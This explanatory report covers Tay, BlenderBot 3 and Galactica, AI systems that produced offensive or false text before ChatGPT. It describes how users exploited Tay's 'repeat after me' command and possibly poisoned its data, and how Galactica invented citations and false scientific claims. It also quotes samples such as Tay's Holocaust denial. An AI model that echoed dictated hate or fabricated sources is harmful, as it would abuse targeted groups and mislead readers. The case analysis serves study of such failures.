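# Chatbots and language models withdrawn before ChatGPT, and what they show about later training

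## The three systems and the question they are used to answer

Tay, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica are AI systems that produced false or offensive text in public before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that ran on Twitter in March 2016. Meta, the parent company of Facebook, released the other two in the second half of 2022. BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot with its own website. Galactica, which was not a chatbot, wrote scientific text on request.

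People often cite the three systems as evidence that later training worked. They argue that companies used to withdraw public language systems within hours or days, while assistants such as ChatGPT, which their makers had trained on human judgements of good behaviour, stayed online. That conclusion may well be correct, but these cases support it less strongly than they seem to. BlenderBot 3 stayed online for months, and Meta had already trained it on human feedback. The three systems also failed for different reasons.

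### The basic terms

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word in a text is (strictly, each next fragment of a word, or token). It writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Engineers first train the model only to predict text, using a very large body of writing. The result, called a base model, can continue text but has not been trained in how to behave towards a person who asks it for something.

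Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example of the difference between a base model and one trained further in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). GPT-3, a base model, might respond to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on some random web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

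Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses people's comparisons between alternative responses. A separate reward model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and further training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well. InstructGPT was trained with both methods. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that labelers hired by OpenAI first wrote demonstrations of the desired behaviour and later ranked the model's outputs. In this report, "tuning" refers to instruction tuning and RLHF together.

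A safety classifier is a separate model that checks messages and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. It does not change the language model, so a company can make a chatbot look much better in public without improving the model behind it. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge the effects of tuning.

A model's learning is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. If the weights stay fixed during use, one user's messages cannot retrain the system for everybody else. In online learning, by contrast, user input changes the system's behaviour while it is running, and nobody reviews the change. A chatbot with fixed weights can still store information, as BlenderBot 3 did when it saved "memories" of its conversations and used them later.

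### What each system was and what became of it

| | Tay | BlenderBot 3 | Galactica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Microsoft | Meta | Meta |
| Launch | 23 March 2016 | 5 August 2022 | 15 November 2022 |
| Type | Chatbot on Twitter with the persona of a 19-year-old American | Chatbot on its own website, with internet search and long-term memory | Text generator for science |
| Learned from users while running? | Microsoft said it would; the mechanism is not public | No; Meta collected feedback for later retraining | No; fixed weights |
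| Tuning and filters | None of the modern kind; canned answers on some sensitive topics | Fine-tuning on crowdworkers' conversations and on human feedback; a safety classifier | No instruction tuning or RLHF; a curated training corpus with task prompts mixed in |
| What went wrong | Racist and sexist tweets, many of them repeated at users' request | Antisemitic remarks; doubt about who was US president | Plausible but false scientific text, some of it offensive |
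| What happened to it | Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours | Stayed online for months | Meta took the demo down on 17 November 2022; the model itself stayed available |

Tay is the oldest of the three systems and the least like the others. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported Microsoft's promise that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to individuals. Two days later, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Microsoft published little about how Tay worked, but Tay came a year before the transformer, the neural network design behind both Meta systems and ChatGPT, so comparing Tay with a modern assistant means comparing two quite different sorts of machine.

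BlenderBot 3 fits the usual story worst, because it did use training on human feedback. Its launch post, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), describes a method called Director, in which a language model generates text and a classifier trained on human feedback accepts or rejects it. This method is not RLHF, and Meta reported that it did better in its tests than reward-based learning. A safety classifier also checked the model's responses and replaced any it flagged as unsafe with a canned reply. Users had to be adults in the United States and agree not to deliberately provoke the bot into making offensive statements.

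Three days after the launch, Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported that the chatbot had expressed antisemitic sentiments and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Meta kept the site open. Joelle Pineau, who managed its fundamental AI research, wrote that the offensive responses were painful to see but that public demos were important for building robust systems. Meyer (2022) covered her defence the next day in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed conversations from the site between launch day and 17 November 2022, and released data that extend beyond that date. They also tested a retrained successor, BlenderBot 3x, on the same public site.

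Meta took down Galactica on 17 November but left another troubled demo running, which suggests that withdrawal depends on a maker's tolerance for embarrassment as well as on a model's behaviour.

Galactica came with very little training in how to deal with users. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) trained it on 106 billion tokens, most of them from scientific papers. To make the model useful for common tasks straight away, they included about 358 million tokens of task prompts, such as questions with answers and texts with summaries. That is roughly 0.3% of the corpus, and only about 5 million of those tokens were dialogue. Taylor and colleagues stated that the prompts were not an alternative to instruction tuning, which they recommended as follow-up work. When the demo opened, users quickly found output that sounded right but was wrong. The demo stayed online for three days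 (VentureBeat, 2023).

### "Before ChatGPT" does not mean "before tuning"

In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in the announcement that the models had been in beta on the API for more than a year, and VentureBeat described a pilot with selected customers during 2021. Tuned language models were therefore in commercial use well before Meta released either of its systems, but they had no free website that anyone could visit.

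OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a "sibling model to InstructGPT" and offered it free to collect feedback and learn about its weaknesses. Its release on 30 November 2022 put a tuned assistant in front of a mass audience, about ten months after tuning had become OpenAI's default. Treating every earlier system as untuned would therefore misclassify InstructGPT and make BlenderBot 3 hard to classify.

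ChatGPT also launched with some of the faults that had led to Galactica's withdrawal. VentureBeat's launch coverage mentions a user who got it to write about the health benefits of crushed glass. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied by asking who needed Galactica now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ChatGPT "very much a research release" with many limitations. It hallucinated from the start, confidently stating falsehoods, as OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post. A year later it had 100 million weekly users. Whether a chatbot stays online is evidently a poor measure of how often it makes things up or otherwise behaves badly.

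### What a fair comparison needs

To credit tuning with an improvement, one would want to compare systems with and without tuning, use the same measure and similar users, and hold everything else constant. The BlenderBot 3 data show how much each condition matters, because a single system can yield very different numbers.

The inappropriate-response rate is the share of a system's messages judged rude, offensive or unsafe, and it depends heavily on who does the judging. BlenderBot 3's own users flagged about 0.1% of its messages as inappropriate. When Xu and colleagues had paid crowdworkers judge a sample of messages from the same conversations, with three people judging each message and the majority deciding, the figure was 1.1%. The users' figure was lower because flagging was optional and they reacted in any way to fewer than one message in twenty. Anyone who compared a later assistant's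 user-flagged rate with BlenderBot 3's crowdworker rate could therefore wrongly conclude that there had been a tenfold improvement.

Users matter nearly as much. Xu and colleagues labelled a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. Users in these conversations tended to provoke the bot or send it toxic messages. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the bot's messages there inappropriate, about four times the 0.59% rate for the same model in ordinary conversations. The mix of users can also shift quickly. The users Meta brought in through a small advertising trial before launch were far less adversarial than those who came after the press stories and social media posts, and they talked much less about divisive politics or Meta. A system that becomes notorious on its first day therefore faces a harder test, because more of its users are trying to embarrass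 it.

Holding everything else constant is the hardest condition to meet. Xu and colleagues came close when they compared BlenderBot 3 with BlenderBot 3x. Both were built on Meta's OPT-175B, and crowdworkers judged their replies to the same sample of conversations. Retraining raised the share of good responses from 85.3% to 94.4%. The researchers also kept BlenderBot 3's fine-tuning data but changed the base model to Llama, a newer Meta model that came in smaller sizes. The larger of the two Llama versions they tried gave good responses 75.8% of the time. Changing the base model therefore lowered the score about as much as retraining had raised it. Galactica and ChatGPT also differ in base model, as well as in maker, purpose and training data.

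Even the look of the page can affect how people rate a chatbot. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, had 40 people talk to the deployed BlenderBot 3 and then rate it. Half saw a version with a simple abstract face, and half saw the same model without one. The group with the face gave higher average ratings on all but one of the reported items, although most participants said that the face had made no difference to them. The experiment was small, and only some of the differences were statistically significant.

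### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

No available evidence meets all of these conditions. Case reports on Tay and Galactica can show why a system failed, and therefore whether tuning was even the relevant remedy. They can't show how often it failed, because Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets and people remember the worst of them. Deployment logs do show failure rates, and they cover people who said whatever they liked to the system, but the maker has little control over who those people are.

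Controlled experiments come closest to isolating the effect of tuning, because researchers can give a base model and its tuned version identical prompts and have the same judges score both. The experiments differ somewhat from real use, since the researchers choose the prompts and the judges are often paid. Incidents involving later assistants happen outside controlled conditions. One incident is enough to refute the claim that tuning cured a problem, but even many incidents can't show how common the problem is unless somebody also counts the conversations that went well. Fabricated references, meaning citations to works that do not exist, are easier to count than most failures because whether a work exists is a yes-or-no question. For a fair comparison, the subject matter and the system's access to web search still have to stay the same.

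Testimony from the people who built and withdrew these systems can explain decisions that measurements don't capture. A year after Galactica, Pineau told VentureBeat that people had been surprised by hallucinations that would hardly be news any more. If that is right, the audience's expectations were part of what changed that year. But Pineau helped run the research organisation that had released Galactica, and so had some reason to see it that way.

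## Tay: a case report

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes the company's description of Tay as a bot that would chat with Americans aged 18 to 24 so that Microsoft could "conduct research on conversational understanding". Users could send Tay selfies for comment, ask it for a horoscope or play Two Truths and a Lie with it. Microsoft took it offline twice within a week of the launch.

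### From launch to accidental return

On the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed Tay's first day from tweets and message-board threads. At 11:00 somebody started a thread about Tay on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where many users enjoy provoking people for fun. For nearly six hours, users there tried things more or less at random, which amused them greatly but, in Thomas's view, did not corrupt the bot. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would copy whatever came after the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan, with proof that the trick worked.

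Before the day was over, Tay had praised Hitler, called the Moon landings a hoax and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer targeted in the online harassment campaign known as Gamergate. Microsoft deleted some of the worst tweets. About 16 hours after its first message, Tay signed off with a tweet saying that it needed sleep. It had posted around 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute.

Microsoft's explanation shifted over the next two days. Its first statement, quoted by Fortune (2016), said of Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) quotes an emailed statement that instead blamed a coordinated effort by users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March, Peter Lee apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction*, writing that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited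 a vulnerability and that Microsoft had made a critical oversight for this specific attack. He took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. BBC's *Tay* pointed out at the time that he did not say what the vulnerability was.

Lee also promised that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, on 30 March, Tay came back online, and Microsoft told CNBC that it had reactivated the account by mistake. The account sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes before Microsoft shut it down again, according to Know Your Meme. Tay posted a joke about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. The loop looks like an ordinary software bug rather than the work of trolls.

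### Dictation

Most of the notorious tweets that outsiders traced seem to have come from the phrase "repeat after me". A user typed it, Tay replied that it would do its best, the user typed something vile, and Tay posted it. The user could then share a screenshot of only that post, which made it look as if Tay had come up with the sentence.

It is less clear how many tweets arose this way. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on a security blog, claims that dictation was almost always the cause, and compares the trick to recording your own voice on a tape recorder and then accusing the machine of talking. The post bases its claim on tens of thousands of tweets, but it gives no count and describes the sample it had shared as small and non-random. The technology site The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and concluded, more cautiously, that copying explained "many" of the nastiest.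 The Verge's conclusion is more reliable, but it still means that much of what made Tay infamous involved almost no artificial intelligence.

Nobody outside Microsoft has established where the function came from. An account in the AI Incident Database describes it as built in, and Walker (2016), in the magazine Reason, called it a poorly conceived piece of programming. In a second post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that Microsoft had taken the function from ALICE, an open-source chatbot that follows hand-written rules. His evidence was an old set of ALICE rules that covers both "repeat after me" and "repeat this".

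The evidence that Tay's habit of repeating users came from ALICE is fairly weak. In the rules Thomas found, only "repeat this" makes the bot echo the user, while "repeat after me" gets a refusal to play word games. An engineer could easily have changed that, but Microsoft has never confirmed that Tay used ALICE. It also hasn't ruled out that Tay somehow picked up the habit from conversations.

### Learning from users

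Microsoft promised that Tay would learn from its conversations but never disclosed how. If Tay kept a separate record for each user, a troll's messages would have changed only its replies to that troll. If it used online learning across all its conversations, a few hundred trolls could have corrupted its replies to everyone.

The best-known technical account of Tay, in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, assumes that Tay learned from everyone it talked to. ATLAS classifies the case as data poisoning, which means corrupting a model's training data so that the model misbehaves later. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces the steps. In this account, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data. Users coordinated to exploit this feedback loop, using "repeat after me" to skew the dataset towards racist language. Tay then began repeating such language, unprompted,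 to innocent users.

ATLAS goes well beyond Microsoft's account. Lee's apology does not say that the attack changed Tay's data, or that uninvolved people received abuse as a result. ATLAS also treats the echo function as the means of poisoning, but a bot can repeat a message without learning from it.

Thomas originally believed much the same as ATLAS. He wrote that the dictated text had entered Tay's language system and could be reused, then looked for examples of this and found none. In an update to his post on Exploring Possibility Space, he said he now thought the claim was wrong and that Tay had only repeated the text when told to. One person's search through a partly deleted record can't rule out poisoning. But the steps in the ATLAS case don't include an example of a dictated phrase resurfacing either, and the hours of fruitless trolling before 16:50 are slight evidence that Tay did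 not absorb abuse quickly.

Chatbots can at least be poisoned in this way. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot became "casually racist" a day or two after going live, and who used the logs to trace the change to one vitriolic user. Microsoft could run a similar check on Tay by taking the phrases that users dictated on 23 March and seeing whether Tay later used them with people who had not dictated them, but it has published no such analysis.

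### Offensive replies that nobody dictated

Tay produced some offensive replies that no user had dictated. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), drawing partly on an Ars Technica analysis from that week, explains the reply as word association. Tay could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and produce something linked to that word in the material it had processed, but it had no knowledge of the event or of what denying it means.

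The same thing could happen with sillier subjects. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas observed that the same sentence pattern applied to Christianity might have had Gervais learning religion from Jesus, and nobody would have minded. On launch day, Tay gave a reporter for MIT Technology Review a worse reply with little provocation. The reporter doubted that it could summarise a Wikipedia entry, mentioning that it had already failed to choose between Katy Perry's music and Taylor Swift's, and Tay responded with a tweet accusing Swift of rape.

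*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that people also used Tay's ability to comment on photographs to get inappropriate remarks about Hitler. That ability may be what Microsoft meant by "commenting skills", a phrase the company did not explain.

It is hard to say whether what users taught Tay that day influenced any of these replies, because Microsoft described the original training material only as anonymised "public data" plus writing by staff, including improvisational comedians. Neff and Nagy add that Tay, like XiaoIce, the Microsoft chatbot in China it was based on, could store recorded conversations, search them and rank possible answers. A bot that works this way can reuse nasty lines it already has stored on its first morning. One of the commentaries Thomas collected argues that Tay was toxic before its public release, but nobody outside Microsoft can test this without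 the data.

### Why Microsoft's precautions missed the attack

Microsoft took precautions. In his apology, Lee listed "a lot of filtering", extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress tests under various conditions. People outside Microsoft could see some of the filtering. Tay gave prepared answers about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after New York police put him in a chokehold, and about Gamergate, though some observers suspected that staff had added the Gamergate reply during the day.

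Microsoft has not explained why these measures failed, but the attack suggests a possible reason. A list of sensitive topics protects a bot only on the topics it includes. An echo function lets users make the bot repeat any sentence, so the list would have to cover every sensitive topic they might raise.

Checking each outgoing tweet for slurs and praise of Hitler would have caught much of what users dictated. It would not have caught "It was made up", which contains no offensive word and was Holocaust denial only because of the question it answered. To catch that, Tay also needed to check incoming messages. The AI expert Azeem Azhar suggested something similar at the time, MIT Technology Review reported. He said Tay could have refused to engage with words such as "Holocaust" or "genocide", or responded to them with a canned remark. Microsoft already had canned remarks about Garner.

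The stress tests may have tested for the wrong thing. Lee wrote that their purpose was to make interacting with Tay "a positive experience". Testers with that goal could easily overlook users who wanted to make Tay endorse genocide. User studies can miss them too, because participants seldom have a reason to break the product or an audience to impress if they do. The trolls had both on 23 March, and one user's discovery reached a whole forum in five minutes.

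Thomas attributed Microsoft's failure to poor quality control rather than a failure to imagine attacks. He thought the "repeat after me" command was probably left over from early development, when only engineers talked to the bot, and that routine checks should have found and removed it. He acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code. If his guess is right, Microsoft could have caught the problem by reviewing a list of its own product's commands, without foreseeing what 4chan would do.

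### The dispute over responsibility

Lee blamed the attackers for the attack and Microsoft for failing to anticipate it. Commentators have argued ever since about how to divide the blame.

Users were partly responsible, since people on 4chan set out to make the bot produce hate speech and celebrated when it did. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* criticizes many news stories for leaving this out and presenting Tay as a reflection of online conversation in general.

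Critics argued, however, that anyone could have predicted the trolls. Twitter had a well-known harassment problem. Neff and Nagy note that researchers had found as early as 2001 that people tended to dominate chatbots and be rude to them. Neff and Nagy also quote the designer Caroline Sinders, who said that if people can teach a bot to be racist, the bot has a design flaw and its maker is at fault. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2016) wrote in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that Microsoft "certainly should have known better" because the established state of the art was of a higher standard, but she gave the company credit for taking responsibility for its mistake.

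Neff and Nagy wanted to avoid choosing a single culprit. They analysed 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April. Some portrayed Tay as a victim that humanity had corrupted. Others portrayed it as a threat, often referring to films such as *The Terminator*. Neff and Nagy found neither view satisfying, and proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for the way a bot's behaviour arises from its design and its users together. They said they were not trying to explain how or why Tay became antisocial. Their theory is therefore compatible with any mixture of dictation and learning, and is little help in deciding what Microsoft should have done differently.

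In *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) replied to this sort of view by separating responsibility from accountability. They argued that everyone who interacted with Tay shared responsibility for what it did, but only Microsoft was accountable for it, and that this accountability included preventing a repeat. Users should answer for their own messages, not for Tay's.

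They also examined 56 news stories, mostly from outlets widely read in Spain. Of these, 40% blamed Twitter users and 17% blamed Microsoft. A third treated the chatbot as a victim, while only 12% considered the women and the ethnic and religious groups it had insulted. The share blaming Twitter users seems at odds with the Santa Clara complaint that journalists excused the trolls. But the stories date from April to November 2016, so they miss the first week, when much of the criticism of Microsoft appeared.

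Miller and colleagues make the most demanding case against Microsoft. They write about "learning software", meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. They argue that developers can't be sure how such a program will behave, so they should expect surprises and are not excused by failing to foresee them. They want developers to begin the learning in a controlled setting with volunteers, to be open about what they don't know, and to submit to something like the ethics review that universities require for research on people.

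Miller and colleagues argue that Microsoft's staff should have monitored Tay closely enough for the public to see none of its offensive output, at least for the first 24 hours. Microsoft could reply that it pulled Tay quickly, but they add that it may have been reacting to the outcry more than to the tweets. Their standard was probably reasonable, even for a bot that tweeted 100 times a minute. If a reviewer needed five seconds per tweet, eight or nine people at a time could have kept up with the average flow. Reviewing would have slowed Tay's replies, which might have made it less fun to use.

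Their argument is weakened by its dependence on Tay having learned its behaviour. If most of the damage came from users dictating text for Tay to repeat, the unpredictability of learning software had little to do with it, because the command worked as it appeared to be intended. That would make Microsoft look worse, since testing an ordinary command is much easier than predicting what a learning system will pick up from strangers.

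### What would have helped without RLHF

Microsoft could have prevented much of the damage with measures that were available in 2016 and didn't involve RLHF or a modern language model. Removing "repeat after me" would have stopped users from dictating what Tay said. Reviewing user messages before they entered the live system would have prevented poisoning, if there was any. Broader filters on questions and answers would have caught some of the rest.

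The replies that nobody dictated, such as the Holocaust answer, are the ones that tuning might have changed. But nobody knows how many of the 96,000 tweets were of this type, and outsiders can no longer count them because Microsoft deleted many of the offensive ones. There is also no tuned version of Tay to compare with the original.

Tay also posted publicly under Microsoft's name, while ChatGPT answered each user in a private window. When someone gets a private chatbot to repeat a slur, the embarrassment is mostly theirs, not the company's. If OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to a Twitter account with a working "repeat after me" command, it could have drawn much the same headlines in 2022, however well it had tuned the model.

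## Galactica: a case report

Galactica generated its falsehoods itself, some of them in answer to honest questions, whereas users had dictated many of Tay's nastiest tweets. Galactica's weights were fixed, so trolls could not have corrupted it after release. The causes therefore lie in how Meta built the model and presented it to the public.

### A model trained on papers

Taylor and colleagues thought search engines were the wrong tool for a scientific literature that grows by hundreds of papers a day. A search engine finds documents, but researchers still have to read them. They hoped a language model could learn from the documents and then write the literature review or encyclopedia article.

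Galactica came in five versions, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Papers and abstracts supplied 83% of the 106 billion tokens of training text. Most of the rest came from computer code, encyclopedias, textbooks and scientific databases, and heavily filtered web pages made up only 1% of the corpus. By contrast, half of the corpus for Google's PaLM consisted of social media conversations. Galactica's corpus was small for its time; GPT-3's had at least 300 billion tokens. The model therefore went through it more than four times. Its developers bet that careful selection could make up for the small amount of text.

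But choosing a model's training data gives only loose control over what it writes. Training rewarded Galactica for predicting how a document would continue. The likeliest continuation was usually true if the fact had come up often enough in the corpus, but otherwise it merely read like a paper.

The team mixed task prompts into this main training instead of tuning the model afterwards, and these prompts taught only a narrow range of skills. More than three-quarters of the prompt tokens concerned the properties of chemicals, and the paper lists no prompts designed to teach the model to decline a request or question a false premise.

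### Citations from memory

In Galactica's training text, the team put special markers around each reference, which consisted of the cited paper's title and its first author's surname. The model learned from this that a title follows an opening marker. To get a source, a user or a program could end a sentence with that marker and let the model continue. After a mention of ResNet, a well-known design for image recognition networks, the right continuation was "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition, He". Galactica generated the title from its weights one token at a time, like all its other text, without looking anything up.

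Taylor and colleagues measured how often the 120-billion-parameter model named the right paper. In two of their three tests, the model had to name the work that introduced a given concept. In the third, it read passages from papers kept out of its training data, each cut off just before a citation, and had to name the work that the human authors had cited there.

| Test | Items | Galactica (120 billion) | Best search system |
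|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning concepts | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Concepts from other fields | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Citations in real passages | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

The search systems were a keyword search, which came second on the first two tests, and two versions of a neural search tool. The better version, which the team had trained on 10 million examples, came second on the third test. Galactica beat them all comfortably, and the team concluded that language models would become a valuable way to explore the literature. But the accuracy score favours Galactica in one respect, because it counts all wrong answers the same. A search system's wrong answers are still real papers from its index, while Galactica could name a paper that nobody had written.

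The third test is closest to ordinary academic writing. At 36.6% per citation, Galactica would match the original authors' choices for an average of about 3.7 citations in a passage with ten (10 × 0.366). If the citations were independent, it would match all ten in about one of every 23,000 such passages.

At least some of the other six or so would be real papers. The test counts only the paper that the human authors cited as correct, but scientists often have several suitable papers to choose from. So a mismatch might be a different paper that supports the sentence just as well, a real paper that has little to do with it, or a fabricated reference to a paper that does not exist.

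The paper's appendix breaks down these errors, but only for a smaller version of the model with 6.7 billion parameters. The team asked it for the papers behind 1,705 machine learning methods and grouped the results by how often each paper came up in the dataset. For papers that came up only once, the model was right 13.8% of the time, invented a title 54.5% of the time, and named a real but wrong paper 31.7% of the time. For papers with at least 500 mentions, it was right 78.6% of the time and invented no titles. The model therefore invented titles most often for obscure subjects, where readers most need help finding sources and are least likely to notice a fake.

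The format of the references mattered too. The team trained a version that identified papers by code numbers instead of titles. For papers with a single mention, it invented only 3.5% of its references, but it got only 1.8% right, and nearly all its other answers were real papers unrelated to the request. Taylor and colleagues chose titles because they gave better accuracy overall, and acknowledged that titles made hallucination more likely. A good part of Galactica's tendency to invent papers therefore came from the choice to use titles, which is unrelated to whether a model has had instruction tuning or RLHF.

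The team had built an index of every reference in its data to run the keyword search. It could also have used this index to check each title Galactica generated and delete those that were missing, which would have removed most fabricated references from the demo but left the irrelevant ones.

### The three days in November

Meta opened the demo on Tuesday 15 November 2022. Visitors could type a prompt and receive a literature review, a wiki article, lecture notes or an answer to a question. On the website, Meta called the model "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further on Twitter that day, saying that people could type in a text and Galactica would generate a paper with relevant references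 and formulas, as quoted in MIT Technology Review.

The research paper was more guarded, though few people who tried the demo are likely to have read far enough to see its caveats. It called verifying a model's output critical for production use, and said that Galactica itself would probably need additions because it still favoured popular papers.

Scientists began posting bad output within hours. MIT Technology Review reported that Galactica made up papers, sometimes crediting them to real researchers, and wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew. He found all the answers wrong or biased, although they "sounded right and authoritative".

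Mathematicians had similar trouble. Johan Commelin entered "Liquid Tensor Experiment", the name of a project to check a difficult modern theorem by computer. The reply, preserved in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2022), described it as a 2007 video game for the Xbox 360 and as the first game to use Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft did not sell until 2010. The same discussion contains a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, apparently also from the demo. It looks professional but states a different claim, which is false. For the prime 3, the numbers 1, 1 and 2 are a counterexample.

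Other users tried to get awful output. *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, an article in The Next Web, listed research papers in favour of eating crushed glass, a wiki article about the advantages of being white, and incorrect instructions for making napalm. The blog AI Weirdness got an article recommending Bigfoot clippings for psoriasis and a reply naming Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine as one that had not had enough clinical trials.

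Both groups of failures happened because Galactica treated a prompt as the start of a document and continued it. Given the title of an article about eating glass, it wrote what such an article would contain if somebody had written one. It had been trained on finished documents, and in hardly any of those is the title followed by an objection that the subject is nonsense. Commelin's prompt was sincere, but the model still processed it as a heading to be followed by an article. Meta could fairly complain about people who requested racist articles, but not about Commelin or Black.

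The demo's content filter made matters worse. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reports that "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" all returned no results. MIT Technology Review found that the demo answered some of these requests with a message that they had not passed its filters and a reminder that this was a scientific language model. The filter blocked "AIDS", a large field of medical research, but let through an article on the benefits of being white. It had much the same weakness as Tay's list of sensitive topics, because it reacted to words and ignored what the text claimed.

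### The critics' case

Black worried most about such text getting into circulation. He argued that writing grammatical science is different from doing science, but that readers would struggle to tell them apart, and he warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes". On this view, a scientific text generator is more dangerous than a rude chatbot because its mistakes are harder to see. A reader has to know the subject to notice a wrong date or a misdescribed theorem, but not to recognise a racist tweet.

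Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the University of Washington, argued more broadly in MIT Technology Review that language models capture patterns in strings of words and so cannot, in principle, work the way companies advertise. Later progress weakens the "in principle" part of that claim, since language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The claim is more accurate as a description of what Galactica could do in 2022.

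AI Weirdness criticized Meta more for promoting Galactica as a model that worked than for the model's failures, which other language models were known to share. Omar Sanseviero of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, made a similar criticism in a thread preserved by the AI Incident Database. He praised Meta for releasing the model openly and called it technically impressive. But he thought the announcement had confused a research project with a finished product, and he wanted clearer disclaimers, a button for reporting bad output and a page design that looked less like a real scientific paper.

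Sanseviero's complaint about the page design is a good one. Readers use the look of a document to judge how far to trust it, and Galactica's text was formatted like a paper before anybody had checked it. A newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, supported the researchers and saw exciting uses for the model, but would have preferred Meta to assess the risk of large-scale fakery before opening the demo.

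Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, according to Vice. It had been up for about two days, although three is the figure in most accounts. Meta posted a statement on the Twitter account of Papers with Code, a website it owned whose founders had worked on Galactica. The company thanked people for their feedback and described the demo as paused, but never brought it back.

LeCun defended the system throughout. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it," he tweeted. "Happy?" A post on a statistics blog at Columbia University criticized his response under the title *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022). The following February, Meta released its Llama model and required researchers to fill in a form to get it. Asked why, LeCun replied that after Galactica people "threw vitriol at our face", VentureBeat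 reported.

Journalists quickly compared Galactica with Tay. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, placed both in a series of AI mishaps. MIT Technology Review wrote that Galactica was not quite Meta's Tay moment but showed the same naivety. That seems right about the companies, since both underestimated the public. But the comparison is of little use for understanding the systems themselves, because removing a "repeat after me" command like Tay's would not have helped Galactica.

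### How Meta's researchers explained it

A year later, Joelle Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta had withdrawn Galactica "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said that Galactica was a research project never meant to be a product, that the release had been low-key, and that people had suddenly expected a tool that would write their papers for them. She conceded that Meta had misjudged those expectations and had published no guide to responsible use.

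Parts of this are hard to accept. People expected a tool that would write papers because LeCun had told them on launch day that it would generate one. Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, also remembers the plans differently. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, he told Nathan Lambert that the team had products in mind from the start and had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor popular with scientists, to build a paper-writing assistant that would supply citations on request.

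Pineau also told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. That may be true, but the paper offers little evidence for it. Taylor and colleagues never compared how often Galactica and other language models hallucinated in long articles, which were what the demo produced.

Taylor has been more self-critical. In a November 2023 statement reproduced in Willison (2023), he wrote that the team of eight, about a tenth the size of other language model teams, was overstretched, "lost situational awareness" and released a demo of "a base model without checks". He said the team had known what criticism to expect but had assumed good faith. They thought they could share the model with all its faults, put four disclaimers about hallucinations on the page and let people see what the model could do.

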